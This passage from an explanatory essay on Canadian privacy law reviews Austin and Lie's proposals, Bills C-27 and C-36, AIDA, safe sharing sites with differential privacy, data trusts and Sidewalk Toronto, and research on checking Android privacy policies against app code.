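The earlier proposal handles the neighbourhood example better, because it covers information about groups and suggests data-quality duties for people who build models. It also allows for collective governance, such as First Nations' principles for controlling their own data. But its definition of privacy risk still concerns individuals. In another commentary for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Jamie Duncan and Wendy Wong argue more directly that Canadian law should protect people from collective harms.

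### AIDA

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the third part of Bill C-27, dealt with some harms that don't depend on identifying anyone. Those responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was "high-impact", a term the original bill left to be defined by regulation. If it was, they would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and notify the minister if it caused or was likely to cause material harm.

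AIDA also had a rule for anonymized data, which the CPPA did not cover. Anyone who processed such data or made them available for a regulated AI activity would have had to establish measures for anonymizing the data and for using or managing them. Regulations would have supplied the details later. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, lists obligations about anonymized data among AIDA's main features.

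The act defined harm as injury or loss to an individual. According to The Logic, critics said it neglected collective harms. One of them, the researcher Christelle Tessono, said the act failed to address the human rights implications of algorithmic systems.

Papernot told the committee that AIDA also needed clearer rules on data governance. Developers who choose data carelessly can end up with a dataset that doesn't represent the population. He and his colleagues had shown that AI systems perform poorly when trained on the output of earlier systems, which he compared to photocopying a photocopy. He warned that this could do the most harm to groups already at risk from biased systems. Papernot credited discussions with Austin, Lie and Nikolov for his arguments about the CPPA, but not for these remarks on data governance.

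Austin's known commentary on Bill C-27 concerns the CPPA, and it is unclear whether she has commented on AIDA. Her arguments suggest a mixed verdict, though this is an inference. She would have reason to welcome duties that continue after an organization anonymizes its data, since she and Lie worry about profiling that identifies nobody. But AIDA focused on individual harm, so it would not have covered a lender that avoids a neighbourhood, unless the result also counted as biased output. Brandusescu and Sieber argue in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025) that a series of missed opportunities delayed the act so much that it died.

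### What Bill C-36 changes

It is also unclear whether Austin has commented on Bill C-36, which does not include an AI statute. The bill addresses some of her objections to the earlier bills and makes others more pressing.

Its definition of "de-identify" is the same as C-27's, except that "though" becomes "although". But it states that de-identified personal information remains personal information, without C-27's list of excepted sections. Section 74 now also requires an organization to consider "the risk of an individual being identified", and doesn't mention direct identification. That makes it much harder for the shop to argue that deleting names is enough.

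The bill also partly addresses Austin and Lie's complaint about section 12. A regulator must consider "all relevant factors" when judging whether a purpose is appropriate, so it could consider harm to a group. The listed factors, however, still concern the individual and the business. Osler's *Key obligations by theme* (2026) notes that a breach of this section would now carry a monetary penalty. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports penalties of up to 3% of global revenue.

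The re-identification ban still applies only to organizations, and it has ten exceptions. One exception lets an organization re-identify people to test whether a model built on de-identified data is fair and accurate, which can be hard to check without knowing who the people are.

C-36 moves away from Austin's position on anonymized data. C-27 required that nobody could be identified by any means. C-36 requires only that there be "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances", and it does not regulate information that meets this standard. C-11 used a similar test for de-identified information but would have continued to regulate it. C-36 also requires the change to the data to be permanent and irreversible, but an organization still has to predict what others will know.

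The advantage for companies that already hold data may also grow. Section 21 still lets an organization use its own data for internal research without consent if it de-identifies the data first. The exceptions to consent no longer include one for socially beneficial purposes, which Austin and Lie had wanted to expand. A hospital that wanted the shop's data for research would need the customers' consent or another exception, such as a new one for legitimate interests. That exception requires the shop to assess the effects on privacy first.

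## Data sharing, data trusts and the inspection of data use

In *Safe Sharing Sites* (2019), Austin and Lie proposed the safe sharing site, where an outside organization sends its analysis to the data, as an alternative to removing names from data and handing over the rest. A hospital could use such a site to learn something from the Halifax shop's orders without receiving them. Data protection law mostly concerns the relationship between a person and the organization that collects her data, but Austin and Lie are interested in that organization's dealings with other organizations.

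### How a safe sharing site works

Suppose the hospital treats many people who slip on ice and wants to know how many of the shop's customers in each postal area bought winter boots. The shop and the hospital both use a site that neither of them runs. The shop gives the site its order records and uses a registry to record the legal authority it claims for sharing them. The registry also lists the data's jurisdiction, who is using the data and why.

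The hospital has to write code for a table it can't see, so the shop can describe the table's columns and size or give the hospital a de-identified copy to test its code on. The site then runs the finished code on the full orders and sends back only the results. Ideally, it also keeps a record of the computation so an independent auditor could check what happened.

Regulators could search the registry, perhaps with automated tools, but the public might not have access. A company may have good reasons to keep its research confidential, and a full audit could expose its trade secrets. Austin and Lie leave each jurisdiction to decide who may see the registry and who may order an audit.

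The registry does not certify that claims are correct, so if the shop wrongly states that its customers consented, the site may still run the hospital's code. But a regulator could find the claim and question it. When a shop privately decides that a table identifies nobody and emails it to a buyer, the regulator may never hear of it.

Austin and Lie doubt that contracts alone can control data sharing. Facebook's policies barred app developers from passing on users' data, and Facebook reserved the right to audit the apps. Data on as many as 87 million users still reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, partly because the company had not suitably checked apps and developers.

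Parts of the design already existed in 2019. Statistics Canada let researchers query some of its datasets remotely without full access, though it limited the number and kinds of queries. Researchers who needed more could apply to work in a secure Research Data Centre, under the same confidentiality rules as the agency's employees. These services were for statistical research on the agency's own data. Austin and Lie want a site that many kinds of organizations can use, which makes it harder to screen out harmful computations.

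Austin and Lie extend the idea to online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction may broadcast her location, device details and browsing to many potential advertisers, including those that lose. In a safe sharing site, each bidder would submit a bidding algorithm and learn only whether it had won and whether its ad had appeared. They don't endorse targeted advertising, and they acknowledge that this design would not answer wider objections to it.

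### Less noise for the same privacy

Results can reveal personal information even if the raw data never leave the site. A user could ask how many customers in B3H bought a maternity coat, and then ask the same question with one named customer excluded. If the answers are 40 and 39, that customer bought one.

Differential privacy guards against this by adding noise to the answers. Privacy losses add up, so a shop that expects many questions must add more noise to each answer. A safe sharing site knows the computation before running it, so it can add only as much noise as that computation needs. Austin and Lie give no figures, but some can be calculated from the shop's orders.

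Suppose the shop will accept a total privacy loss (ε) of 0.5 and divides it equally among the counts it expects to release. As before, the noise for each count has a scale of 1 divided by that count's share of ε.

| Counts the shop plans for | ε for each count | Noise scale | Error in 95% of answers is at most about |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.01 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

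If the shop doesn't know what the hospital will ask, it might plan for 50 counts. The error would then be 300, which would make the answers useless for a neighbourhood with 400 customers. If the hospital's code contains only two counts, the error falls to 12, and the total privacy loss is still at most 0.5. The error falls further if the counts cover different postal areas and each customer appears in only one of them. Removing one customer then changes only one count, so each count can use the full privacy loss of 0.5.

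The saving depends on the hospital asking no more questions. If it requests two more counts a month later at the same accuracy, the combined loss rises to 1. The site would have to keep one running total across everyone who uses the shop's data, because users could compare their answers. The shop could also add less noise by running the hospital's code itself, so the site's contribution is an independent operator and a record.

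Austin and Lie also suggest that the hospital could develop its code on a de-identified copy and then get "the true and precise answer" from the raw data. This conflicts with the argument for adding noise, since exact answers would expose the customer who bought the coat. A site could give exact answers only where they couldn't reveal anything about an individual, which is hard to know in advance.

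Machine learning makes the problem harder because the result that leaves the site may be a trained model, and researchers have extracted information about individual training examples from such models. Altering the data before training gives some protection whatever method the developer uses, but makes the model less accurate. Austin and Lie point to work that builds differential privacy into the training itself.

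### Evidence that the other side holds

A lawsuit can depend on data that only one side has. British Columbia sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, under a statute passed for the purpose, and used its health databases to work out causation and damages. The statute barred the companies from getting individual health records. Philip Morris asked for anonymized versions of several databases so it could do its own analysis.

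The province offered access through a Statistics Canada Research Data Centre, and some other tobacco companies agreed. Philip Morris refused. It complained that Statistics Canada would control the analysis and could vet what left the centre, and that the province, its opponent, could obtain the audit trail. It also argued that accepting would mean giving up litigation privilege, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the company on the wording of the statute, without deciding what data a fair trial requires.

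Austin and Lie suggest these problems might not arise with a site independent of both sides. The company's experts could have submitted their own code, and a court could have kept the record of their work from the province. That would answer the complaint about the audit trail, but the vetting would remain, because any site has to check results for leaks before releasing them. Statistics Canada was not suing Philip Morris either, so the company might also have objected to a new operator.

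Austin and Lie extend the example to disputes over decisions made by algorithms. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan, and she believes its model treats her neighbourhood unfairly. People who challenge such systems often ask for the source code, but a machine learning system's code may reveal little about why she was refused. The training data might reveal more, for instance that the model learned from very few loans in her area. The lender can't give her thousands of other borrowers' files, but her expert could test them inside a safe sharing site under a court's supervision. The noise that protects those borrowers would distort the results most if her neighbourhood had few loans, which is when she would most need an accurate answer.

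### What people mean by a data trust

A safe sharing site doesn't decide who should have access to data. People often propose a data trust to make that decision, but they use the term for very different things. Austin and Lie cite the Open Data Institute, which found five common meanings, among them a store of data, a legal structure and public oversight of access. In a 2017 British report, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti used the term for standard frameworks and agreements, and said that these trusts were not legal entities.

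Austin and Lie find three functions mixed together in these uses. One is deciding who may use the data and for what, another is making sure that the sharing is lawful, and the third is providing a technical means of sharing, such as a website where anyone can download the data or a site that runs other people's code. A city could set up an admirable board to make the decisions and still expose its residents by publishing badly de-identified files.

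In a legal trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of other people or for a purpose the law permits. Austin and Lie see some promise in trusts for data that Canadian privacy law neglects, such as data about a neighbourhood. The trust would act as the data holder and decide on requests, and a safe sharing site would carry out its decisions.

The law recognizes ownership of data only in limited circumstances, so it isn't clear that the trustee of a data trust would have any property to hold. Enforcement is also a problem. When a trust benefits particular people, they can take a bad trustee to court. A trust that manages a city's data in the public interest looks more like a trust for a purpose, and courts have often refused to uphold such trusts, unless the purpose was charitable, because nobody could enforce them. Ontario law keeps some of them valid by turning them into powers, but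 nobody can enforce those either. Guernsey has legislated to make such trusts enforceable, and Austin and Lie think that data trusts may need legislation too. That would make data trusts less appealing, since they were meant partly to avoid waiting for the legislature.

### Sidewalk Toronto

Toronto came close to trying a data trust. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons* recounts that in October 2017, the public corporation Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced a joint plan for a "smart city" district on the waterfront. Under Sidewalk Labs' 2018 proposal, sensors and cameras would collect data in the district, and a Civic Data Trust would manage the data. The project would de-identify the data immediately and make them public by default. Austin and Lie objected that anyone could use public data for any purpose, and that nobody could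 predict what techniques for re-identifying people would exist in five or ten years.

The company's full plan of 2019 called the body an Urban Data Trust and gave it authority over "urban data", which the earlier proposal had defined broadly as data collected in the physical environment. Sidewalk Labs contrasted this with "transaction data", which people agree to provide. According to the Centre for Free Expression (2019), the company argued that individual consent is hard to obtain in public spaces, for example from people walking past a camera.

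Austin also thinks consent does little in such cases, but the new category of urban data leaves out other data that can reveal the same information. If a woman walks to a shop in the district and pays by phone, the street camera produces urban data and her payment produces transaction data. Both can show where she was that afternoon, but the trust would govern only the urban data.

Austin and Lie returned to the project in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments* (2021), whose subtitle refers to lessons from the trust's failure. Their main legal objection, reported in CBA National's *Designing data trusts*, was that the trust would be a private corporation, so neither PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for business, nor Ontario's law for public bodies would apply to it. In their words, this put it "entirely outside of the public regulatory framework for privacy protection". The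 likely reason PIPEDA would not apply is that it covers commercial activity, and a private body that only rules on requests for data may not be engaged in any. Ontario has no general private-sector privacy statute to fill the gap.

Sidewalk Labs had also designed the body that was supposed to regulate it. According to CBA National, Waterfront Toronto essentially delegated the design of privacy governance to a vendor. The Centre for Free Expression similarly argued in 2019 that the company's role made the trust look not fully independent.

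Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, gives more attention to the range of people with an interest in the data, some hoping to benefit from them and others to avoid harm. She points out that the trust was to govern both the collection and the sharing of a novel category of data. Austin and Lie's site would help only with the sharing, and collection raises separate questions. The decision to put a camera on a corner is partly about the street itself, and the people who live there may care about it even if nobody ever shares the footage.

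Botero Arcila (2025), writing about cities, wants reform of data governance law, and also of local law and other fields that she considers better equipped to deal with unequal power. Her position fits Austin's view that privacy law should address power, but it also suggests that much of this work belongs outside privacy law.

Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, blaming financial constraints brought on by the pandemic. The trust never operated, so the case is evidence about its design and the objections to it, but not about how such a body would have behaved.

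### Overseeing the operator

A safe sharing site also needs a regulator, because its operator could misuse the data. The Toronto Region Board of Trade had suggested that the public library run a data hub for the Sidewalk project, overseen by Ontario's privacy commissioner. Austin and Lie see the appeal of using an existing regulator that already has powers, but they worry that the commissioner would apply a law centred on individual privacy, which does little about unfair treatment of a neighbourhood.

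They would prefer that the sites be regulated separately. An organization that used a certified site would automatically meet some of its duties under each privacy law that applied to it, and the site would have to meet one set of standards. This would simplify matters for everyone, but somebody would first have to write the standards and persuade several regulators to accept them.

A site could also be an attractive target for hackers. Austin and Lie think the risk may be lower than if an organization kept its own data, provided the site holds only that organization's data and has competent staff. But some projects need to combine data from several sources, and a thief who broke into a site holding both the shop's orders and the hospital's patient records could learn much more than from either alone. Austin and Lie left this trade-off to future work. They also warned that high costs could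 leave the sites open only to commercial users.

### Checking privacy policies against code

A company can write something untrue in a registry, just as it can in a privacy policy. Austin, Lie and their students have studied how often privacy policies are wrong. Austin and Lie's *Towards Dynamic Transparency* (2018) describes the group's prototype, which compares an Android app's privacy policy with what the app's code does. The federal Privacy Commissioner helped fund the prototype, which led to the law journal article *Automating Accountability* (2021), by Lie, Austin and colleagues.

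Sun (2018), one of the article's co-authors, explains the underlying method in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Android Privacy Policies*. Software picked out policy sentences that mentioned a type of data, such as location. Paid online workers then judged whether the policy disclosed that the app collected that data. Sun kept only the judgements on which all five workers agreed, and used these to train a machine learning classifier to assess other policies. A separate program traced each app's code to check whether the app sent the data over the internet. If it did and the policy didn't disclose this, Sun counted the policy as inaccurate.

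Sun measured the classifier with F1 scores, which combine how many of the policies it put in a class belonged there with how many of the policies in that class it found. A perfect score is 100.

| Type of data | F1, policies that disclose collection | F1, policies that don't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Location | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Contacts | 94.3 | 90.7 |
| Device identifier | Not measured | Not measured |

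Sun had only one usable example of a policy that mentioned device identifiers without disclosing their collection, too few for a test. The other scores are high partly because Sun excluded the policies the workers disagreed about, on average a third of them, from training and testing. A regulator would have to deal with those vague policies too.

Sun then examined 757 pairs of apps and policies and reported that an average of 59.5% of the policies failed to disclose collection. This average weights the three types of data equally, although 404 of the pairs concerned location and only 19 concerned contacts. Pooling all the pairs gives a similar figure, about 57%. The apps date from 2014, so the result may not describe current ones.

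About 87% of the failures involved code that the app's developer hadn't written. Developers often add other companies' ready-made libraries to show advertisements or count users, for example, and these libraries may collect data for their makers. According to the University of Toronto's *Article on Automating Accountability posted* (2022), many developers apparently had trouble understanding the libraries' privacy policies or didn't read them. The researchers first wanted to help consumers, who face more policies than they can read and may find them hard to understand. They came to think that developers and regulators also needed the tool, as did companies such as Apple and Google that want to hold app developers to their rules.

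Austin and Gillian Hadfield, then director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, raised the same problem in a submission on Ontario's plans for a private-sector privacy law. According to the institute's *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians*, they argued that existing legal models treat data as moving between an individual and one organization, when third parties are often involved.

*Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) proposes a way to follow data after a person has shared them. It is meant for services such as open banking and healthcare, where people want to know how third parties use their data and to hold those parties accountable for misuse. A safe sharing site would make that easier for any data that passed through it. But an advertising library can send a customer's location straight from her phone to the library's maker, and a regulator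 would find no record of that transfer in the site's registry.
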